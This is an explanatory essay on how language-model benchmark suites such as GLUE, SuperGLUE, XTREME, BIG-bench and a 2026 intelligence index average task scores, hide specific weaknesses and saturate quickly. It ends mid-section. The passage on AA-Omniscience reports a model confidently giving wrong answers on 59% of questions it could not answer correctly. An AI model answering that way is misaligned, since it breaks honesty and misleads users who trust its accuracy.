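# Why broad benchmark scores for language models hide specific weaknesses and go out of date quickly

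## How a benchmark suite turns many tasks into one score

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to classify, answer or write. Researchers compare language models by giving them the same test, which is called a benchmark if a field has agreed to use it this way. A benchmark has one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to aggregate performance, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, an overview of practice in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language).

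A task is a type of problem, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An instance is one test question together with the model's result on it, and a dataset is the collection of instances used to test a task. A metric is the rule for turning a model's answers into a number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A benchmark suite is a collection of test datasets for different tasks, published together and usually summarised by one score. A leaderboard is the public table that ranks models by that score. These scores are also used outside research labs. For example, the AI Index Report for 2021 used results on a suite called SuperGLUE as a proxy for progress in NLP as a whole.

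Critics of these suites complain that one score is too coarse to show where a model fails, and that a fixed test soon stops being informative. The two complaints often appear together, but they concern different parts of the process. Following one model through a suite makes this easier to see.

### From single answers to a published number

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight English tasks and used them to test BERT, a Google model whose variants performed best at the time. In the task called BoolQ, the model reads a short passage and answers a yes/no question that someone typed into Google. One passage describes Barq's, a root beer that the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and the question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. BERT answered 77.4% of the 3,245 test questions correctly, or about 2,510, but that score doesn't show which 730 or so it got wrong.

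In MultiRC, the model reads a paragraph and marks each of several candidate answers to a question as true or false, and more than one can be true. SuperGLUE scores the task with two metrics. Exact match gives credit only when the model judges every candidate for a question correctly. F1 combines precision, the share of candidates marked true that are true, with recall, the share of true candidates that the model marked true. If three of five candidates are true and the model marks only two of those three as true, its precision is perfect and its recall is two thirds, so it gets an F1 of 0.8 on that question but an exact match of zero. Over the whole test set, BERT scored 70.0 on F1 and 24.0 on exact match. SuperGLUE averages the two metrics before combining tasks, so BERT's MultiRC score is 47.0.

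The table lists all eight tasks. The last column shows the score of a dummy system that always gives the most common answer, or does the nearest equivalent.

| Task | What the model does | BERT's results | BERT's task score | Dummy system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers yes/no questions on a passage | 77.4 | 77.4 | 62.3 |
| CB | Judges whether a text supports a claim | 75.7 / 83.6 | 79.65 | 35.05 |
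| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 70.6 | 70.6 | 50.0 |
| MultiRC | Marks candidate answers true or false | 70.0 / 24.0 | 47.0 | 30.7 |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name in a news item | 72.0 / 71.3 | 71.65 | 32.95 |
| RTE | Judges whether one text follows from another | 71.6 | 71.6 | 50.3 |
| WiC | Judges whether a word has the same sense twice | 69.5 | 69.5 | 50.0 |
| WSC | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 64.3 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

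BERT's eight task scores add up to 551.7. Divide by eight and the result is 68.96, which the leaderboard shows as 69.0.

The WSC row shows that BERT did slightly worse on pronouns than a dummy system that never reads the question. A reader couldn't tell this from BERT's average of 69.0. The dummy system averages 47.1, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero.

SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic datasets, whose results appear beside a model's score but are not included in the average. One consists of sentence pairs labeled with the linguistic phenomenon they involve, such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 100 is perfect, BERT scored 23 on this dataset and people scored about 77. The other, Winogender, has pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. BERT's accuracy on it was 51.7%, close to chance.

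### What GLUE and SuperGLUE were for

The pattern comes from an earlier suite, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combines nine English tasks from existing datasets: one on whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), one on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), three on paraphrase and similarity (MRPC, QQP and STS-B) and four on inference (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI). Accuracy is the most common metric, but CoLA uses a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, and STS-B uses two correlations with human ratings of similarity. If a task has two metrics, they are averaged to give one task score. The overall score is a macro-average, which gives every task equal weight regardless of its size. This average alone determines a system's place on the leaderboard. *GLUE* also includes a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples for studying errors, which Wang, Singh and colleagues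 asked users not to treat as a benchmark.

The coarseness was deliberate. The GLUE team wanted to reward models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another, so it included tasks with very little training data, where a separate model for each task would struggle. An average suits this purpose because a system can't reach the top by excelling at only one task. GLUE also had a practical purpose. Bowman explains in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* that researchers from outside NLP were increasingly trying out their techniques on language tasks, sometimes on problems that were no longer open. GLUE gave them a ready-made set of open problems.

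SuperGLUE has the same aim but uses harder tasks, chosen after models had passed the estimate of human performance on GLUE. Its team looked through about 30 proposals for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but the systems of the time could not. The team wanted a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" toward general-purpose language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticizes the "general-purpose" framing for suggesting that success on a handful of chosen tasks is progress toward a full solution of language understanding. The score measures only how a model did on those tasks, so it can't be used to decide whether they represent such progress.

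### XTREME: averaging over languages as well

GLUE and SuperGLUE cover only English. *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) is a multilingual suite that covers nine tasks and 40 languages. The languages span 12 families and two isolates, Basque and Korean. Two tasks involve classifying sentence pairs, two labelling words (parts of speech and names), three finding the answer to a question in a passage, and two finding a sentence's translation in a large set of sentences. Where a task needs training examples, the model gets them only in English and is then tested in the other languages.

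Until then, researchers had tested multilingual models on scattered tasks and often on closely related languages. *XTREME-R* (2021), which introduced a successor, describes the original as an attempt to unify this fragmented field and speed up work on transfer between languages. Hu and colleagues modestly called the suite "a glimpse into a model's true cross-lingual generalization capability".

XTREME averages scores first across languages and then across tasks, as its results for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, show. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, its accuracy was 80.8% in English and 49.7% in Swahili. The mean over all 15 XNLI languages was 65.4%. XTREME then averages this mean with the scores for the other eight tasks, which gives 59.8. For each of the three question-answering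 tasks, the score used is the average of F1 and exact match.

A single language can count for very little in the final XTREME score. Swahili's XNLI result makes up 1/135 of the total, because XNLI is one of nine datasets and covers 15 languages. If multilingual BERT had been as accurate in Swahili as in English on that task, a gain of 31 points, its XTREME score would have risen by about 0.2 points. Burmese appears only in the name-recognition dataset, which covers all 40 languages, so it makes up 1/360 of the total. The number of people who speak a language doesn't affect its weight. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by weighting languages by population as well as equally.

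### BIG-bench: rescaling before averaging

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is much larger. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, count 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, on subjects ranging from linguistics and physics to social bias and film recommendation. Contributors chose tasks they believed the language models of the time could not do. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the purpose was to evaluate the capabilities and limitations of language models, which is broader than GLUE's aim of finding a model with a general ability to read English.

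With so many kinds of task, raw scores have no common scale. Guessing is the plainest difficulty. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, used 62 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench whose questions have anywhere from two to 34 possible answers. Blind guessing earns 50% with two options and about 3% with 34. BIG-bench therefore normalises each task's score before averaging. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula, here multiplied by 100:

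$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}}$$

If "low" is the score for guessing and "high" is 100%, a model that gets 60% on a two-option task has a normalised score of 20, and one that gets 60% on a 34-option task has about 59. A model that gets 45% on the two-option task scores −10 because it did worse than chance.

Sources differ on what the upper anchor, a score of 100, represents. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) equates it with the performance of human experts, while Pawitan and Holmes describe it as very good performance, with experts expected to score close to 100. Longjohn and colleagues say that a sensible "high" score is harder to choose than a sensible "low" one, because the low score can always be set at the level of guessing.

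The BIG-bench score is the mean of these normalised scores, and when the suite came out the best models averaged less than 20. That figure is not directly comparable with BERT's 69.0 on SuperGLUE, which is not normalised. Rescaling the SuperGLUE averages in a similar way, with the dummy system's 47.1 as 0 and the human estimate of 89.8 as 100, gives BERT a score of about 51. Rescaling does not always make much difference, however. The Gopher team subtracted the chance level from the score on each question and found much the same broad pattern across tasks.

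### What the plain mean assumes

The last step is the same in all four suites. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of model $i$ on task $j$, after any averaging or rescaling within the task, and let there be $J$ tasks. The aggregate score is the unweighted mean:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{ij}$$

"Unweighted" is a slightly misleading word. Longjohn and colleagues give the general form as a weighted sum, $\sum_j w_j s_{ij}$, whose weights add up to one, and the plain mean is the case in which every weight is $1/J$. A suite that uses the plain mean therefore treats its tasks as equally important, so a point gained on pronouns counts exactly as much as a point gained on film reviews. The SuperGLUE team said it chose this simple approach because it had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks.

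When a benchmark suite weights its tasks equally, each question counts for more in a task with fewer questions. WSC has 146 test questions and BoolQ has 3,245, so one correct answer in WSC raises the SuperGLUE score about 22 times as much as one in BoolQ. GLUE's test sets vary even more in size, from 146 instances to 391,000.

The formula also gives every point equal weight, wherever it falls on the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 counts the same as a rise from 89 to 99, although the latter removes ten of every eleven remaining errors and may be far harder to achieve. GLUE and SuperGLUE also do no rescaling, so they average tasks on which guessing scores 50 with tasks on which it scores 0. Other rules, such as the geometric mean or an average of ranks, make different assumptions.

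Above all, the mean lets a strength cancel a weakness. Consider two invented models on four tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 92 | 64 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 80 | 60 |
| Cause and effect | 60 | 80 |
| Reference of pronouns | 48 | 76 |
| **Mean** | **70** | **70** |

Models A and B tie on the leaderboard, but A is the better choice for sorting customer reviews. B is better for working out which party "it" refers to in a contract, since A does no better than a coin toss on the pronoun questions if they have two options.

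Real models with different strengths can also get the same average score. The systems that the GLUE team tested at launch included a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent neural network, trained on each task separately, and InferSent, a ready-made tool that turns sentences into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Both averaged 63.9. The BiLSTM led by 15.7 to 4.5 on grammaticality, while InferSent led by 75.6 to 64.4 on sentence similarity, taking the mean of that task's two correlations. Each lead is 11.2 points, so the two differences cancel in the average.

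### Two complaints that come apart

The two systems tied at 63.9 even though one was better at grammar and the other at similarity. This difference was visible in their task scores, but averaging hid it. Reporting the task scores, as the GLUE website did, or breaking the results down further would preserve this detail without requiring new questions.

The average hid specific weaknesses even though GLUE was new and the best system tested in its paper averaged only 70.0, which left plenty of room for improvement. A suite that replaced every question each month would still hide such weaknesses if it published only the mean.

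The other complaint is that a static benchmark, one whose questions stay fixed after release, can become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near its observed ceiling that the remaining differences are too small to tell them apart reliably. This can happen even without averaging over tasks. SQuAD 2.0 has a single task, answering questions about a passage, and models passed the human level on it within about a year of its release, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*. If models A and B both scored 98 or 99 on each of the four tasks in the table above, the full table would separate them no better than the mean, and telling them apart would require harder questions.

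The two faults often occur together, and then the average is a poor guide to how outdated a suite is. When the SuperGLUE team declared GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress, the best system averaged 88.4 against an estimated 87.1 for people, but it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. On GLUE's diagnostic set, the best models reached a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

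*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models had surpassed the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks. Readers can identify the remaining tasks, about a third, from the task-by-task results but not from an overall mean. Researchers used the task-by-task results to build BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that excludes, among others, every task on which the best reported model already beat the average rater.

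## The case that a single score hides where a model fails

A well-known example of a misleading average comes from face recognition. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, describes a system that classified 90% of faces correctly as male or female. That average hid a large gap between groups. A later breakdown showed that the system misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

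The 90% also depends on whose faces are in the test. For example, if darker-skinned women make up a fifth of them, they account for about seven of the ten points of error, and the error rate for everyone else is just under 4%. If their share drops to 2%, the unchanged classifier scores about 95.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to language tests. If a share $w$ of the instances needs a certain skill, and accuracy on those instances falls by $d$ points while the rest stay the same, then

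$$\text{fall in the average} = w \times d$$

If a model's score on 5% of the instances falls from 95% to 40%, its average drops by 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points. A gain of 2.9 points on the other 95% of instances would cancel the loss, and the leaderboard would show no decline.

A benchmark suite dilutes the loss further, as XTREME does with Swahili. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, so a model could lose 55 points on one of them and its overall score would fall by 0.27 points. Burnell and colleagues expect this to get worse, because more capable systems need more varied benchmarks to cover what they can do. They single out the BIG-bench leaderboard for reducing a rich set of results to a number that is hard to interpret. They object less to its weighting tasks equally than to the habit of doing so without explanation.

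Anyone with the result for every test instance could break down an average score, but researchers seldom publish these results. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. It describes the field before large language models, so it isn't evidence of current practice. The reasons Burnell and colleagues give for incomplete reporting are more likely to still apply. Conferences limit space, leaderboards reward a higher total, and researchers worry that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a follow-up paper.

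Examining individual errors has sometimes changed people's view of a system. One image classifier seemed excellent at telling ships from horses until an analysis showed that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source of the picture. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that looked only at the average might replace the radiologists with the system, but these errors are a reason to use both.

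Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines:

1. Researchers should break results down by the features that affect performance, or might, and explain any averaging.
2. Benchmark builders should aim at specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each instance with them.
3. Researchers should release every system's result on every instance.
4. They should also release information about the instances themselves, so that other people can run their own analyses.

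Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. Labelling instances is slow, and choosing the right labels takes expertise. Small slices (subsets of instances that share a feature) also produce false alarms. A model whose true accuracy is 80% will score 64% or less on a slice of 25 questions about one time in twenty, so an analyst who checks a hundred such slices should expect about five to show apparent weaknesses by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied tests, statistical corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, naming the features in advance.

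### Skills that are not in the test

More detailed reporting can expose a weakness only in something the suite tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in the *Sesame Street* book that inspired its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. The paper argues that a "general" benchmark is similarly limited, because it contains a finite set of tasks that nobody chose according to a plan.

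The argument is that success on a few tasks supports a claim about general language understanding only if those tasks represent the rest. To choose representative tasks, a benchmark's builders would need a map of the abilities involved, or at least a theory of them. The GLUE teams had neither. They collected suggestions from colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licences, data formats and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting suites have no tasks on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what a speaker means. They also mix knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Adding more tasks would not help, since even a larger set could not cover everything.

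The paper also lists negation among the omissions, which is only partly fair because SuperGLUE's unscored diagnostic set covers some of it.

Another objection is that an average gives every point equal value. The paper quotes the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

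The paper accepts that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks in GLUE, but objects to inferring "general" understanding from that. The fact that a test is finite can't settle whether this inference is sound. Every driving test covers only a few streets, but examiners still learn something from it because people who drive well on those streets tend to drive well on others. Whether language models' abilities are correlated in this way is an empirical question, which factor analyses of many benchmarks address. The museum argument does establish that benchmark builders should give readers some evidence for the inference.

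*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Of the papers, 78.2% defined that ability, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity.

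In 61.2% of the benchmarks in the review, the ability being measured was a composite of several others, so a single score can hide a weakness in one of them. "Agentic capability", for example, may include working out what a user wants and producing output in a set format. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately, though they accept that a combined measure is useful when no single one is adequate. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance in which questions were asked.

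These percentages are less exact than they look. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, which is understandable for questions such as whether a definition is "contested". Even if the 16% were off by several points, it would still be low.

The complaint is widespread. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical papers from several disciplines in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and report that benchmarks often reveal little or nothing about the specific ways a model fails. But they found the papers by following citations outward from the museum paper, and kept only those mainly about the faults of benchmarks. This makes their review a poor guide to how often the critics are right, though it is a good guide to what they think.

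### What suite builders did about it

Some researchers began building alternatives before most of these criticisms appeared. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 paper by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, introduced CheckList, which borrows the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. The user lists the capabilities a model should have, such as handling negation or names, and writes three kinds of tests for them. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a review should not make a model rate it as more positive.

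CheckList produces a grid of failure rates, with no overall score. It exposed frequent failures on simple negation in commercial sentiment-analysis services that did well on ordinary accuracy tests. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. However, somebody has to think of a weakness before the tests can find it.

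XTREME-R, the successor to XTREME, applied the idea to a benchmark suite in 2021. It covered ten tasks and 50 languages, and added a set of CheckList tests translated into those languages. It kept an average score, but its interactive leaderboard also let users split a model's results by features such as answer length.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released by Stanford researchers in 2022, went furthest. Its builders started with a grid of scenarios, each combining a task, a type of text and a language, and marked the ones they had left out. This partly answers the museum objection, because readers can see what is missing. For 16 core scenarios, they measured seven things wherever possible: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Burnell and colleagues cite HELM as proof that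 releasing instance results is feasible, since its builders released them for many models across the entire benchmark. Even so, the leaderboard ranked models by a single win rate.

None of the three is a current standard for evaluating models, but parts of them are still in use. HELM's builders have moved on to newer leaderboards, including HELM Capabilities (2025), which uses five scenarios with one main score each and ranks models by the mean. This returns to something like the GLUE format, although users can still read the individual prompts and responses. The idea behind CheckList's invariance tests survives in Bean and colleagues' recommendation that new benchmarks include variations of the same question, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

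Multilingual testing has become narrower in at least one prominent place. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, rates their multilingual ability on multiple-choice questions in 16 languages, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It reports this rating separately and leaves it out of its main index, which mostly tests English text.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

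That main index, the Intelligence Index, is now used much as the GLUE leaderboard once was. It is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports.

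One of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, measures how accurately a model answers factual questions and whether it declines when it can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy, again behind Claude Fable 5.2. But at its highest effort setting, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. This is awkward for users because the model's high accuracy encourages them to trust it, even when it is wrong.

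The index penalises this only lightly. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and the share of such questions on which the model held back makes up 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, its index score would rise by 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points, the same calculation as in the invented example above. That isn't trivial on this index, where one point separates the two models that GPT-6.2 Astra overtook, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). But a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a model lost 2.75 points because of guessing, weak physics or poor code.

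An index score can also rise while the weakness grows. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 51%, well below the 92% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was 59%. Artificial Analysis revised the test between the two measurements, so the eight-point rise is approximate. At a weight of 5%, that rise lowered the newer model's index score by about 0.4 points, which its gains elsewhere more than offset.

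The hallucination rate would be no better on its own. It is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, however little it knows. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which, as its name indicates, has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

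The index covers guessing, but it doesn't cover how well a model judges research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking the model to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the test includes only the labels in which they reported strong confidence. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that a human researcher would agree with those labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and published the result as *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

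Random guessing would score about 50% on this test. With only 92 pairs, the standard error of a score is about five points, so even Claude Fable 5's 60% is only just distinguishable from chance. A score slightly below 50% therefore would not show that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to prefer the opposite of what the researchers prefer. It is safer to conclude that the model, which ranks second overall, showed no sign of the skill on this test. Reweighting the Intelligence Index would not reveal this, because none of its nine tests measures anything similar.

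A high index score also does not guarantee that a model can do real office work well. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite published by the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

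### Are task scores enough?

One objection is that suites such as GLUE already publish a score for each task, so readers can look up where a model fails. The firm that compiles the index itself published the 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in an article.

A model can rank first overall without being the best at a particular task. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its index in October with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place on 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second on 57. In the accompanying breakdown, Claude Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the other six between them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on hard physics problems and GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, so a physicist who relied on the overall ranking would choose the weaker of the two for physics.

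But a task score is itself an average, and one task can mix many skills. HLE-Diamond, a test of very hard questions that is also part of the index, shows how this works:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions (500) | 78% | 78% |
| Knowledge questions (500) | 58% | 50% |
| **Task score** | **68%** | **64%** |

The two models tie on reasoning questions, and Claude Opus 5.5's small lead comes entirely from knowledge questions. The task scores alone suggest that it is a little better at hard questions in general. The source of its lead is visible only because somebody labelled each question as reasoning or knowledge. Knowledge is hardly a single skill either. The AA-Omniscience benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics at its launch (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*), and a model's overall accuracy could hide poor results on several of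 them. Methods such as EvalTree now sort a benchmark's questions by skill automatically, which reduces the work of labelling.

Sorting a benchmark's results by question type can't reveal a weakness that none of its questions test. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. A score can also suggest a weakness that the model doesn't have. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a special format, and a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format looks weak at the subject.

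Splitting a benchmark score by field also leaves a small sample in each field. In November 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Critics of single scores want this kind of detail. But if the tasks were spread evenly, each field would have only about 19, and a difference of two or three successes on 19 tasks is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

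Following the last two of Burnell and colleagues' guidelines, on releasing results for each instance and the information needed to interpret them, would let outsiders look for groups of questions on which a model does poorly and check the ones that others report. Benchmark builders have instead been withholding more. In the October version of the Intelligence Index, tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of the weight, the largest share in the index's history up to then. One of these tests, FrontierCode 2.0, keeps its coding tasks private to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Publishing the tasks would let anyone analyse them, but the next generation of models might then train on them.

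## The case that fixed benchmarks go out of date too fast

Even if secrecy keeps a benchmark's questions out of training data, the test gets easier for each new generation of models, because its difficulty is fixed while the models improve. If models improve faster than people can write harder questions, the best models will pass a benchmark early in its life. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's latest AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

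### The record for five suites

The table dates each suite by its paper.

| Suite | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 (88.4) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 (90.3) |
| XTREME | March 2020 | About 68 | 93.3 | Not in its first year |
| BIG-bench | June 2022 | Below 20, normalised | Average rater | April 2022, on 58 tasks |
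| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 56.6 | 67.7 (average rater) | October 2022 (73.9) |

The GLUE benchmark had no human score for the whole suite until May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019) published one in *Human vs. Muppet*. The best system at the time scored 83.9, about three points lower. Within about six weeks, the model XLNet passed the human score. In *Dynabench*, which introduced a platform for continually refreshed tests, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) write that GLUE saturated within a year, though XLNet passed the human score about 14 months after the GLUE paper.

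Accounts of how long SuperGLUE lasted disagree, partly because they measure between different events. The paper appeared in May 2019 and the public leaderboard in August. By October, Google's T5 model had scored 88.9, less than a point below the human estimate. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported the first single model to pass that estimate, with 89.9 against 89.8. It also reported a combination of several models that led the leaderboard on 6 January 2021 with 90.3. SuperGLUE therefore lasted 20 months counting from the paper, or 17 from the leaderboard, but T5 had almost matched the human estimate within six months of the paper.

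Google's PaLM model had a higher combined score than the average human rater on 58 BIG-bench tasks, though a lower one than the best raters, before the suite's own paper came out. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported this in *PaLM* in April 2022. Google could already test the model on these tasks because contributors had been adding them in public since 2021.

BIG-Bench Hard was meant to collect the tasks on which language models had not yet beaten the human baseline, but the paper that introduced it also reported a model beating that baseline. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) first asked OpenAI's Codex model for answers alone, and it scored 56.6. When they prompted the same model to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 73.9. The score rose because the researchers changed the prompt, without using a new model.

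These dates support the claim that benchmarks age quickly, but they don't show that lifespans are shrinking steadily. SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE, and the best XTREME score rose by more than 13 points in the suite's first year but remained well below the human figure. Matching an average rater is also easier than matching the best ones. The best raters scored 94.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still below that in June 2024, 20 months after the benchmark's release, when Anthropic reported a score of 93.1.

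### Where the human scores came from

The human baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE come mostly from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman gave workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and called the result a conservative estimate. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took four of the eight human scores from earlier papers and collected the other four. Their workers practised on up to 30 examples, checking each answer against the official one. Those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median could take the real test, usually 100 randomly chosen questions. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one.

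The human score on BoolQ, the yes/no task, was 89.0, with a standard error of about three points because it came from a sample of 100 questions. BoolQ makes up an eighth of the SuperGLUE score, so an error of that size moves the human average by about 0.4. DeBERTa beat the human average by 0.5 with the combined models and by 0.1 with the single one. The date on which models "passed" people on SuperGLUE therefore depends partly on which 100 questions the workers were given.

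The other suites measured human performance differently. BIG-bench's organisers hired expert raters, who could search the internet, and reported both the average and the best score. They cautioned that people could score higher than even the best result. XTREME's human score draws largely on earlier results for English datasets and leaves out several of the nine tasks, so it is a weak guide to how well people do in 40 languages.

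Models also had more practice than the people they were compared with. BERT trained on 9,427 BoolQ examples, while a crowdworker practised on 30 at most. This matters most where the right answer is debatable. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes. A person answers according to their own reading, but a model can learn from thousands of examples which reading the annotators usually prefer, and so outscore any one of them without understanding the sentence better. Bowman and Dahl cite an analysis of several inference datasets that found about 20% of examples significantly ambiguous.

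Weak human scores also shaped what went into SuperGLUE. Bowman, who worked on the suite, writes with Dahl that its team had to exclude the large majority of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. The original SuperGLUE paper gives practical reasons as well, but it lists some tasks where BERT clearly beat the crowdworkers. On PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%. On a task of predicting how much distress a reader felt at a news story, BERT's predictions correlated with the true ratings at 0.55, and the crowdworkers' at 0.35.

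Wang and colleagues found it hard to train workers on this task, and noted that their human baselines depended on clear instructions and on the workers' effort. They did not conclude that BERT understood people's distress better than people do. Either way, a suite builder could not use the task to show further progress, because the model already scored above the human baseline.

Models that did well on the saturated benchmark suites still had obvious faults. T5 nearly matched the human score on SuperGLUE, but results on the suite's Winogender diagnostic showed that it was far more sensitive than people to irrelevant gender information when working out whom a pronoun referred to. The DeBERTa team wrote that its own model was nowhere near human-level language understanding.

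### How typical these suites were

Five well-known suites could be exceptions. *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The study traced how the best published result on a benchmark changed over time and sorted the curves by shape. Some rose steadily, some levelled off, and some stayed flat before a sudden jump.

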